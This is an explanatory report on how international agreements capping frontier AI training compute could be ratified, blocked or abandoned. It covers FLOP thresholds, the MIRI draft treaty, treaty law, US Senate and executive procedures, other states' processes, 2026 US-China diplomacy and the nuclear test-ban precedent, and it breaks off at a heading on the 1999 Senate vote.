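# Ratification and withdrawal risk in international agreements on frontier AI training

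## What an agreement on frontier AI training would contain, and how a state becomes bound by it

An international agreement on frontier AI training would be a treaty, or a less formal arrangement between governments, that limits the size of the training runs that produce new AI systems. "Frontier" runs use about as much computation as the largest of their time. As of late November 2026, no such agreement is in force, and no government has announced formal negotiations on one. However, researchers have written several model texts, and the general law of treaties already sets out how a state would join, change or leave such an agreement.

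Suppose that specialists from the United States, China and a dozen other countries agree on how many arithmetic operations a training run may use, how to count them, and what inspectors may look at inside a data centre. Their governments sign, but then one of the two states that lead in AI declines to ratify. The limit does not bind that state, even though nobody has found a fault in the technical work, and the others now have much less reason to accept it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that a United States that paused alone might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A joint pause by the United States and China, with no enforcement elsewhere, would probably hold for a couple of years before the next developer caught up. Both figures are rough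 guesses from 2025, and the gap between developers shifts with every new model.

### FLOP thresholds, and why chips make them checkable

A FLOP threshold is a legal limit on the total number of arithmetic operations that may go into training one AI system. (FLOP stands for floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications of which training consists.) There are two ways to arrive at the total, C, for a given run. From the developer's side, a common rule of thumb for language models is

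C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters in use (the adjustable values inside the model) and D the number of tokens, or word fragments, of training text. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24. From the outside, the same total is

C = chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds of running

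An inspector who knows how many chips a site holds and how long they have run can calculate an upper bound on C without reading the developer's code.

Proposals for a training limit therefore emphasise hardware. AI chips are expensive and specialised, and they come through a very narrow supply chain, whereas algorithms and data have no such bottleneck. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement by Scher and colleagues points out that NVIDIA designs most of the chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American nonprofit that argues for halting the race to superintelligence, and Scher and colleagues work there.

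Lower limits are harder to verify because inspectors must find much smaller clusters. Runs at the frontier need thousands of chips and are hard to hide, but a run could reach 10^24 FLOP, a figure that recurs in the drafts, with far fewer. NVIDIA's H100, which Scher and colleagues use as their unit of computing capacity, performs at most 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At half that speed, about 260 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in ninety days. They would cost around $8 million at 2025 prices.

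The number of operations is also only a proxy for what governments worry about. Scher and colleagues would rather limit training by the capabilities of the finished system, but nobody can predict these with confidence before training. Proposed thresholds therefore vary. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals and finds thresholds for international rules ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25, and an executive order by President Biden, which his successor has revoked, used 10^26. The paper also records a dispute over whether to count only initial training or to include later refinement and the computation used to run the model.

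A fixed compute threshold becomes looser over time as training becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given capability fall by a factor of three each year. If that held for four years, a training run of 10^24 operations would achieve what takes about 8 × 10^25 today. Somebody must therefore have the power to lower the threshold, and much of the politics of an agreement concerns who that is and who can overrule them.

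### The MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues wrote their text as a treaty of fifteen articles with commentary, and they offer it as an illustration that negotiators would rewrite. It is meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, which Article II defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The draft prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a government must report the run in advance, with its code and data, and on-site inspectors from both the United States and China must approve it in writing. Anyone may conduct runs below 10^22 FLOP without permission. Further training of models that existed before the agreement has a separate ceiling of 10^23 FLOP.

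Some models that were already public when the draft appeared exceed its upper limit. DeepSeek-V3 is one, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models over the limit by mid-2025. The limit would therefore stop frontier training altogether, whereas a higher one would have let some of it continue under supervision.

To make compliance checkable, each party must move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities within 120 days of entry into force, and must update its register of them at least every 90 days. A cluster of 16 running at full speed takes about a week to perform 10^22 operations, the point where monitoring begins, and about two years to perform 10^24. Inspectors would at first need constant physical access to the chips, because mechanisms for chips to report their own use are still at an early stage. The draft also restricts some research, since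 better algorithms would allow a developer to do more under the same limit.

Two bodies run the agreement. The Executive Council, which begins with the United States and China as its only members, sets policy and the budget, and acts by consensus. Under it, a Coalition Technical Body tracks chips, monitors training runs and keeps a list of permitted training methods. The Council appoints the Technical Body's Director-General for four years. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips and which Beijing does not accept as a state, gets a side arrangement modeled on the one that already lets international inspectors into its nuclear plants.

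The draft deliberately leaves several details to later annexes: the exact definition of an AI chip, the full list of controlled chipmaking equipment, how inspectors would monitor a training run, and the procedure for certifying that chips have been destroyed. Scher and colleagues cite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as a precedent, since each country settled the details of inspection separately with the International Atomic Energy Agency. The precedent is reasonable, but deferring these details means that a government could ratify the main text and keep arguing about the annexes for years.

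### Two other model texts

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), an earlier draft treaty, uses the same upper figure as the MIRI draft but provides for far fewer institutions and procedures. It would ban developing, possessing or using systems above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10^24 FLOP and require national regulation from a "Danger Threshold" of 10^21 FLOP upwards. It counts 32-bit operations, while the MIRI draft counts either 16-bit equivalents or the operations actually performed, whichever is higher, so 10^24 FLOP does not mean quite the same in the two texts. States would report their own large concentrations of hardware, and would negotiate later over an agency to verify the reports and access for outside evaluators. The parties would review the upper threshold in Geneva at least once a year, and the future agency would adjust both thresholds,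 but the draft does not say whether the parties or the agency would prevail if they disagreed.

Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend, crossing the compute threshold triggers oversight rather than an automatic ban. Auditors examine the model and the developer's information security and governance, and an international network of AI safety institutes (government bodies that test advanced models) can pause development if it finds the risks unacceptable. States with large AI industries might find this easier to accept, because development continues until there is evidence that the risks are too high.

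The problem is the trigger for a pause, which depends on a finding that a model is too dangerous. Two competent inspectors with the same records should arrive at much the same count of operations, but they may not agree on whether a model is too dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues themselves describe model testing as an immature science, and they cite the British institute's view that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. A state that disliked a pause would therefore have respectable grounds to dispute the finding.

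### From a text to an obligation

None of these drafts is binding until states take a series of steps. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) sets out the rules for those steps. China is a party to the Convention. The United States signed it in 1970 and has never ratified it, though American governments accept many of its rules as customary law.

Governments first negotiate a text, then adopt it with the agreement of every state that took part or, at an international conference, by two-thirds of the states present and voting (Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, Article 9). They also establish the text as authentic and final (Article 10). Adoption does not bind any state to the agreement.

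Article 11 lists ways a state may consent to be bound by a treaty, including signature, an exchange of documents, ratification and accession, and allows any other means on which the states agree. Signature alone can bind a state if the treaty so provides (Article 12), and two governments can bind themselves by exchanging documents (Article 13). States usually sign an important treaty and then ratify it (Article 14), while those that did not sign commonly join by accession (Article 15). Ratification is an international act in which the state exchanges its instrument of ratification with the other side or deposits it with an agreed depositary (Article 16). The state's constitution may require a parliamentary vote first, but that vote does not bind the state internationally. A state can consent to part of a treaty only if the treaty permits it or the other contracting states agree (Article 17),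 so a government could not simply accept the 10^24 limit and refuse the inspectors.

Years can pass between signature and entry into force, and Article 18 covers the interval. A state that has signed subject to ratification must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. A state that has already ratified has the same duty until the treaty enters into force, unless this is unduly delayed.

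This interval is unusually dangerous for AI training. The MIRI draft lets people keep using models that exist when it enters into force and only caps their further training, so every developer has a reason to finish the largest run it can before that date. Such a run would arguably defeat the agreement's purpose, since the purpose is to stop capabilities from advancing and nobody can recall a model once copies have spread. But the draft plainly permits the use of older models, and a government's lawyers would say so. In any case, a signatory can end the duty not to defeat that purpose by giving notice that it will not ratify.

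Article 24 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a treaty set its own conditions for entry into force. If the treaty sets none and the negotiating states have not agreed on any separately, it enters into force only when all of them have consented to be bound. Miotti's draft would enter into force 60 days after any two states had ratified it, so it could become law between two countries that have no large data centres. MIRI's summary of its fifteen articles lists none on signature, ratification or entry into force. If the final text also lacked entry-into-force terms and the states agreed on none separately, the default rule would apply, and any one negotiating state could block the treaty by refusing consent.

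Under Articles 39 and 40 of the Convention, the parties may amend a treaty by agreement, but unless the treaty provides otherwise, an amendment, like the treaty itself, does not bind a party that has not accepted it. A training limit could hardly work that way, because different countries would soon have different limits. In the MIRI draft, the Executive Council approves amendments by consensus, so a country that joined later would in effect accept in advance whatever the United States and China agreed to change. The draft also provides for a review conference every three years and allows a country to withdraw on twelve months' notice.

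A single state can interrupt this sequence in four ways. It can refuse, which means taking part in the negotiation but not ratifying, whether or not it signed. The treaty then never binds that state, and it binds nobody if the state is pivotal, meaning that its refusal alone prevents entry into force. The state can reopen the bargain by demanding new terms after the negotiators have settled the text, as a condition of ratifying or staying. It can withdraw, which means lawfully leaving the treaty, usually after a notice period. The treaty then continues for the other parties, unless it had only two, in which case it ends. Or the state can stay and withhold enforcement, by blocking or not carrying out the inspections and penalties on which the limit depends. These overlap in practice, since a threat to leave, for instance, is often a way of reopening terms.

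### What experts can settle and what stays with governments

Of the three texts the MIRI draft gives the fullest account of who decides what.

| Matter | The technical body | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP thresholds, cluster size, scope of restricted research | Proposes changes; the Director-General can impose an urgent one for 30 days | The Executive Council must approve anything longer, and any member can veto |
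| Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Receives the report, monitors the run and can order a pause | American and Chinese inspectors each give or withhold written approval |
| Permitted training methods; exemptions for uses such as medicine | Keeps the list and grants the exemptions | Any Council member can veto |
| Suspected violations | Gathers reports and supports the inquiry | The Council approves challenge inspections and confirms violations; states decide on sanctions or force |
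| Budget, Council membership, amendment, exit | No power of decision | Full control |

The technical body can thus settle questions of measurement, such as how to convert 8-bit operations into 16-bit ones, how many chips a building holds, and whether a log is consistent with the site's power use. It can also take fast action that lasts for a month. But even routine approval of a medium-sized run requires inspectors who represent the two leading governments.

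The threshold is only partly a technical quantity. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because, they write, nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed all come from people who want international rules, yet they differ by a factor of ten thousand on where those rules should start. More expertise would narrow that range somewhat. But a government considering ratification must also decide how much risk to accept and how much of its lead in AI to give up in exchange, and expertise would not answer those questions.

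Each government also keeps the power to make its own companies comply. A treaty article that requires a party to move its chips into declared facilities does not by itself give the government control of privately owned chips. Scher and colleagues cite the 1998 US statute that applied the Chemical Weapons Convention to American firms, and they suggest that Washington could take over chips by eminent domain and compensate the owners. So a state that ratifies still faces a second political decision at home, and chip owners may object.

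### Where diplomacy stands

Talks between the United States and China have not yet come close to producing a limit on AI training. When Presidents Trump and Xi met in September 2026, they agreed to a dialogue about AI and a channel for incidents, with the next exchange due by November (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The November date came from the White House (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), which also said the two men had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

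The outcome of the November exchange is unclear. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik on 11 November, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had announced that the dialogue now existed and that the two sides were setting up the incident channel. He expected exchanges on how to test advanced models before release. In that account, he did not describe a session or its results.

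Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit hosted by China. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He added that the two countries would keep competing for AI supremacy. Three days before the meeting, the US government had tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese firms rent abroad. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

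Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump told reporters that he and Xi were going to do "joint guardrails". He gave no details of their content, timetable or application, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Article 18 does not apply to an understanding that has no text.

At the APEC summit, Trump had also said he opposed any global regulation that could control or restrain AI and promised not to let it happen, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. This position can be reconciled with guardrails between two countries, but hardly with a cap on training, which is designed to restrain the technology. Based on its president's stated position, the United States would currently be the state in the opening example that says no.

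In MIRI's sketch of a path to its agreement, secure channels between officials and advance notice of major training runs come before any negotiation on verifiable limits. The incident channel fits that early stage, but none of these announcements mentions advance notice of training runs. The year's remaining occasion was the G20 summit in Miami, which was still to come when Trump spoke. In July, *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) had described the summit as a likely setting for another meeting of the two presidents.

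## Who inside a major state decides to join or leave

In the United States, a treaty needs the support of both the president and two-thirds of the Senate. In China and Russia, the legislature's vote now follows a decision by the top leadership. The European Parliament has more than once voted down a finished agreement. Negotiators of a training limit would therefore have to persuade different people in each capital. How long their consent lasted would also vary.

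### The two-thirds rule

Under the US Constitution the president makes treaties with the Senate's advice and consent, "provided two thirds of the Senators present concur". When all 100 senators vote, a treaty needs 67 votes in favour and 34 senators can block it. Absences lower both numbers. If 97 senators vote, 65 must vote in favour and 33 can block.

The president may decline to ratify a treaty even after the Senate consents. Senators can also attach conditions to their consent, and the president must accept them to ratify, according to *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan 2023), a guide for members of Congress. A reservation, which changes US obligations under the treaty, also needs the other side's acceptance. If the Senate removed the role for Chinese inspectors from the MIRI draft, China would have to decide whether it still wanted the treaty.

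The Senate does not have to vote on a treaty. A treaty it has not approved stays with the Foreign Relations Committee from one Congress to the next, as the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea has since 1994. Delay is much more common than outright rejection. Senators have voted down just over twenty treaties since 1789, including the nuclear test-ban treaty in 1999.

| Treaty | Text ready | Senate vote | Yes votes needed | Wait |
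|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genocide Convention | December 1948 | 83–11, February 1986 | 63 | 37 years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | January 1993 | 74–26, April 1997 | 67 | 4 years |
| New START (US and Russian nuclear arms) | April 2010 | 71–26, December 2010 | 65 | 8 months |
| Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities | December 2006 | 61–38, December 2012 (failed) | 66 | 6 years |
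| Kigali Amendment (refrigerant gases) | October 2016 | 69–27, September 2022 | 64 | 6 years |

The disabilities convention fell five votes short in the Senate, even though backers including the former Republican leader Bob Dole argued that it required nothing beyond existing American law. The Senate can also act quickly, as it did when it approved NATO membership for Finland and Sweden by 95 to 1 within a month of the signing in July 2022.

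Even the shortest wait in this range is long compared with the pace of AI progress. If training efficiency keeps tripling each year, a wait as long as New START's would let developers get about twice as much out of the same number of operations.

### Routes that avoid the two-thirds vote

US presidents mostly avoid the Senate's treaty procedure. *Treaties and Other International Agreements* (2001), a study prepared for the Senate, lists 702 treaties and 11,698 executive agreements between 1939 and 1989. Executive agreements include those that Congress authorises or approves by ordinary legislation and those the president makes on his own authority. These two kinds have very different consequences for a limit on private companies.

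An agreement submitted to both houses needs a simple majority in each, though ending Senate debate on a bill usually takes 60 votes. The North American Free Trade Agreement passed the Senate this way in 1993 by 61 to 38, five votes short of the two-thirds a treaty needs. President Nixon used the same route for arms control in 1972, when Congress approved the SALT I interim agreement by joint resolution. That agreement froze the number of American and Soviet missile launchers for five years.

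A single bill could both approve an AI agreement and impose the cap on companies, but it would also let the House of Representatives, which has no vote on treaties, reject the agreement.

Congress can also authorise a type of agreement in advance and keep a right to object, as it has done for civilian nuclear cooperation. President Trump's nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia can take effect after a 90-day review unless Congress adopts a resolution against it, according to Gulf News' *2 US senators move to block Saudi nuclear deal*. A president can veto such a resolution, and opponents would need two-thirds of both houses to override the veto. So 34 senators, the number that can block a treaty, would be enough to save the agreement. No such law exists for AI training, so Congress would have to pass one first.

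An agreement made on the president's authority alone is faster but much weaker. The extent of this authority is disputed, and courts have said little about it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026). The Supreme Court has upheld it for settling claims against foreign governments, which is very different from regulating an industry. The Arms Control and Disarmament Act also requires a treaty or new legislation before the United States takes on an obligation to limit its armaments "in a militarily significant manner". Opponents would argue that this covers frontier models because the armed forces use them. Supporters would answer that a commercial training run is not an armament. No court has decided the question.

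Even a valid agreement of this kind would give the president no new power over OpenAI or Google. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills without authority from Congress, even though the country was fighting in Korea. A president who wanted to cap private training would need authority from an existing statute. Export-control law covers chips sent abroad, and President Biden used the Defense Production Act to require developers to report their largest training runs, but a court probably would not read that act to allow a ban. The president could, however, limit what the government's own laboratories and armed forces train.

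A non-binding political commitment requires no consent from Congress, and it creates no legal duty for anyone. The Congressional Research Service's recent examples include a memorandum with Iran from June 2026 and a multilateral understanding on the military use of AI. Trump and Xi's November understanding on human involvement in military decisions is less formal still, since the two governments put it in none of the written statements they released after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI" stands for super intelligence.)

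Since 2023 the State Department has had to send Congress the text of significant non-binding instruments. But according to the Congressional Research Service, the law explicitly requires the department to put oral agreements into writing only when they are binding. The law also exempts instruments that the Defense Department makes under its own authority. Congress might therefore never receive a text of the "joint guardrails" that Trump announced. The texts it does receive often come late. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, reports that a review by the GAO, Congress's audit office, covered 311 agreements and instruments over eighteen months and found that the State Department had sent nearly a third of them late.

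### Why a ratified treaty may still need a statute

In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had violated a treaty on consular rights by not telling 51 Mexican prisoners that they could contact their consulate. The court required a review of their convictions, and President George W. Bush instructed state courts to comply. Texas refused in the case of José Ernesto Medellín, who was on death row, and the Supreme Court sided with Texas.

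In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the justices accepted that the International Court of Justice's ruling bound the United States internationally. But they held that the treaties behind it were not self-executing, meaning judges could not apply them as domestic law until Congress passed a statute. The president could not make the ruling enforceable by his own order, and Texas executed Medellín that August.

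A company that exceeded a treaty cap on training runs would probably not have broken American law unless Congress had written the cap into law. Lawyers generally accept that a treaty cannot create a crime without legislation, so criminal penalties, at least, would need a statute regardless of the treaty's wording.

Congress can take months or years to pass the law that implements a treaty after the Senate consents to it. The Senate consented to the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress didn't pass the statute applying it to American firms until October 1998. For about eighteen months, the United States belonged to a treaty that it could not fully carry out in private chemical plants. President Reagan was more careful with the Genocide Convention. The Senate consented in 1986, but he waited to ratify it until Congress had made genocide a federal crime in 1988.

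In December 2020, with the support of the main manufacturers, Congress ordered a phase-down of the gases covered by the Kigali Amendment, nearly two years before the Senate voted on the treaty. American firms were already paying to comply with the statute by the time of the vote, so senators knew what the treaty would cost those firms. If Congress likewise limited AI training by statute before the Senate voted on a treaty, other governments would not have to rely on a promise that Congress might not carry out. But the statute would also restrict American companies before China had accepted any limit, unless it took effect only when China joined.

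### Who can take the United States out

The US Constitution has no rule on leaving treaties. In December 1978 President Carter announced that the United States would end its defence treaty with Taiwan, which allowed either side to leave on a year's notice. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued, arguing that Carter needed legislative approval. In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979) the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed without deciding who was right. Four justices thought the matter was a political question for the other branches. Justice Powell thought the case was premature because Congress as a whole had not opposed the president. Only Justice Brennan would have upheld Carter's decision on its merits.

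Powell's view suggested that a court might have to rule if Congress legislated against an exit. Congress came close to testing this with the Open Skies Treaty, which let 34 countries fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. The defence act for 2020 required the administration to notify Congress at least 120 days before giving notice of withdrawal. On 22 May 2020 the Trump administration gave the other parties the six months' notice the treaty required, but it had not given Congress the 120 days' notice. In September the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions the executive branch treats as binding, concluded that the requirement was unconstitutional because the power to withdraw belongs to the president. The United States left on 22 November.

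Waiting those 120 days would have left the final decision to President Biden. If the administration had notified Congress in May and then waited, the exit would not have taken effect until March 2021, and Biden could have cancelled it after taking office in January. Instead, the withdrawal was complete before he took office, and in May 2021 he decided not to rejoin.

Congress passed a stronger rule for NATO in December 2023. The president may not withdraw from the North Atlantic Treaty without the approval of two-thirds of the senators present or an act of Congress, and may not spend federal money on withdrawing without that approval. Congress could put the same clause in a statute on AI training, but it is uncertain whether the clause would hold. The Office of Legal Counsel's 2020 reasoning against a waiting period would also apply to a ban on withdrawal, and someone with a right to sue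 would have to bring the case before the notice period ran out.

#### Is an agreement made without Congress easier to leave?

The usual example is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which restricted the country's nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The Obama administration treated it as a political commitment and never submitted it as a treaty. Congress had passed a law giving itself time to disapprove the deal, and 58 senators voted to end debate on a resolution of disapproval, two short of the 60 needed. The deal therefore survived with the support of 42 senators, far fewer than a treaty requires. On 8 May 2018 President Trump announced that the United States was leaving and would restore its sanctions. He needed no vote in Congress and had no notice period to observe.

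Treaties with overwhelming Senate support have not fared much better than the Iran deal. The Senate approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by 88 to 2 in 1972 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty by 93 to 5 in 1988. Presidents George W. Bush and Trump withdrew from them in 2002 and 2019, respectively, without asking the Senate. Both treaties required six months' notice, which the Iran deal did not, but the Senate's vote added no further obstacle. Some informal arrangements have lasted, such as the Missile Technology Control Regime, a 1987 political understanding on missile exports that has survived every change of president since.

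A domestic statute would probably restrain a president more than either form of agreement. If Congress had written a training cap into law, withdrawing from the treaty would not repeal it, and companies would still face penalties for exceeding the limit. How much the statute restrained a president would depend largely on its drafting. Obama could lift sanctions on Iran, and Trump could restore them, because Congress had let presidents waive them. A president could end a training cap just as easily if it applied only while the treaty was in force, or if the law let the president suspend it for national security. A hostile administration could also enforce the law less.

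### China, the European Union and Russia

Under China's constitution, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify or abrogate important treaties. The committee has about 170 members and normally meets every two months. The State Council, China's cabinet, submits the treaty, and the president ratifies it once the committee has approved it. A 1990 law requires this procedure for treaties that conflict with existing Chinese law, among others. The State Council can approve lesser agreements itself.

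China's Communist Party leadership decides before the committee meets, and the committee is not known to have voted down a treaty that the leadership wanted. The leadership can time the vote to suit diplomacy. The committee approved the Paris Agreement on the same day in September 2016 that Xi and Obama jointly submitted their countries' documents for joining it. When China does not want to be bound by a treaty it has signed, it leaves the treaty unratified. It signed the nuclear test-ban treaty in 1996 and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1998, and has ratified neither.

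Xi's agreement to a training limit would do much more to secure China's participation than a US president's signature would do to secure that of the United States. Beijing would face a greater risk that domestic politics would keep its partner from fulfilling its promise. Washington's risk would be that Beijing reversed its decision without a public debate to give warning.

The EU could realistically refuse an agreement at ratification. The Council, where the member governments sit, authorises negotiations and concludes the agreement, usually by a qualified majority of at least 15 of the 27 states representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Parliament must consent before the Council concludes an agreement in any field where the two make ordinary laws jointly. They made the AI Act that way, so an agreement on the same subject would most likely need Parliament's consent.

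The European Parliament has used its power to reject agreements that had already been negotiated. In February 2010 it voted 378 to 196 to reject an agreement that gave American investigators access to bank-transfer data, then approved a revised version five months later. In 2012 it rejected the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement by 478 to 39, and the EU never joined. Parliament also has a say in withdrawals. In 2024, both Parliament and the Council approved the EU's withdrawal from the Energy Charter Treaty.

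National security remains the responsibility of each EU member state. If a training agreement touched on it, the member states would probably have to join individually alongside the EU, which would involve every national parliament. This would matter most in the Netherlands, where the government licenses the export of ASML's chipmaking machines.

Russia needs a federal law, passed by both chambers of the Federal Assembly and signed by the president, to ratify an important treaty or to leave one it has ratified this way. In the 1990s this requirement was a serious hurdle. President Yeltsin's opponents were strong in the lower house, the State Duma, which did not approve the 1993 START II nuclear treaty until 2000. Under President Putin the chambers follow the Kremlin. He announced on 21 February 2023 that Russia would suspend New START, and both chambers passed the law the next day.

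### Where Congress stands on an AI agreement

Congress has never voted on a limit on AI training, so the evidence of how it would respond to one is indirect. On 23 September 2026, the day before Trump and Xi were due to meet, 17 senators, all Democrats, asked Trump to seek a formal agreement with China on how companies develop, test and use frontier models. In their letter, quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, they called for technical verification that both sides are keeping to the terms. They also asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in development, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026).

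The 17 signers are about a quarter of the 67 senators needed to approve a treaty, but the letter does not show how many would vote for one. The signers endorsed talks without seeing a text, and some of them might reject a cap that stopped frontier training altogether. Some senators who did not sign might support such a cap. The letter also does not specify a treaty, so an agreement approved by both houses would satisfy it. Senate Democrats have other demands as well. IANS notes that their leader, Chuck Schumer, was pressing Trump at the same time to restrict China's access to American chips. Beijing might well want those restrictions eased in return for accepting inspectors.

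The most far-reaching proposal in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. It would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new federal department had written safety rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Landes (2026) reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the pause would cover systems trained with more than 10^25 operations. That threshold is ten times the upper limit in the MIRI draft. The bill would also direct the United States to pursue international agreements, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). If it passed, much of the domestic law a treaty needs would already exist, but it is still in committee in both houses.

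Bipartisan bills would require much less. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) describes two in the House. One would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful models, and the other would require independent audits and let the government intervene when a model poses catastrophic risk. In the Senate, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, talks between Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a safety bill had stalled by late September.

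That month the Republican senator John Kennedy also failed to advance his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). A single objection defeats such a request, so the failure is weak evidence of how many senators opposed the bill. There is some Republican interest in AI safety, but so far it concerns domestic safeguards rather than a limit shared with China.

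Democrats gained nine Senate seats in the November 2026 elections and will hold a 56–44 majority from January, according to KSL's *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats* (2026). If every senator votes and every Democrat supports a treaty, it will still need 11 Republican votes. New START won 13 in 2010, so this is possible, but that treaty renewed a familiar kind of limit on weapons and did not restrict a leading American industry. An agreement approved by both houses would need four Republican votes to end debate in the Senate, plus a majority in the House, which Democrats will also control.

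None of these votes can happen until a president concludes an agreement, because only the president can negotiate for the United States. Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* reports that Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that his country "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control AI". His other objections concern money and the race with China. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that after the November summit Trump said he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but that he would not accept rules that destroyed trillions of dollars of value. In the same account, Treasury Secretary Bessent called Chinese models dangerous and said the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier.

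Congress could impose a cap by statute without Trump's support, but if he vetoed it, supporters would need two-thirds of the House as well as the same 67 senators.

If Trump changed his mind, the Senate might be less of an obstacle for him than for a Democratic president. Republican senators would find it easier to support a limit that their own party's president had negotiated, as in 1988, when nearly all Republican senators voted for Reagan's missile treaty.

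## Refusing to ratify after the experts have agreed

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions, however small. Government scientists had spent the previous twenty years working out how to detect violations. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and it is still not in force thirty years after it opened for signature. The CTBT is the closest precedent for a leading state refusing to ratify a limit on AI training after experts have fully worked it out.

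### The scientists' work from 1976 to 1996

An underground nuclear explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does, so inspectors of a test ban have to tell the two apart. Western and Soviet-bloc experts meeting in Geneva in 1958 considered a network of up to 170 stations on land. It would have identified nine-tenths of the earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion, which is about a third as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Inspectors would have had to investigate the rest. The Americans expected about 100 of these unexplained events a year, while the Soviets, who did not want foreign inspectors on their territory, expected about 20. Nobody built the network, and a 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground.

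Console (2025), in *The GSE Story*, traces the next attempt to two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, who had concluded that occasional meetings of experts would never produce a result. In July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva took up their idea and created the Group of Scientific Experts. Governments asked the group to specify a worldwide network of seismic stations, the links between them and the centres that would process their data, but did not ask it whether to ban testing. Seismologists from the United States, the Soviet Union, India and Pakistan took part during the Cold War, and by 1986 a Chinese scientist had joined them.

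The group's design had to fit the telex lines of the 1970s. Each station would routinely report a few measurements of every signal it picked up, such as arrival time and strength, and would send the full recording only when somebody asked about a suspicious event. The group tested the short reports worldwide in 1984 and added full recordings in 1991. In January 1995 it began running a prototype data centre in Virginia, with more than fifty countries taking part. The tests relied mainly on natural earthquakes, so the group could check that the system worked without anyone breaking a ban. Inspectors of a training limit could practise in a similar way, by measuring permitted training runs whose size the developer had already disclosed to someone else.

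Negotiations on the treaty itself ran from 1994 to 1996. Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, who worked at the Norwegian seismic institute NORSAR, write in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban* that the diplomats drew heavily on the group's results. But the diplomats limited the technical staff to supplying data and left each member state to decide for itself whether a country had cheated.

The scientists' agreement did not produce a political one even in Geneva. *30 years later* (2026), by IPPNW, an international federation of physicians against nuclear war, recounts that the conference's talks ended in August 1996 without the consensus it required. India had refused to accept a ban while the nuclear powers would not commit to a date for disarming. Supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. President Clinton was the first leader to sign, on 24 September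 1996.

### The Senate vote of October 1999

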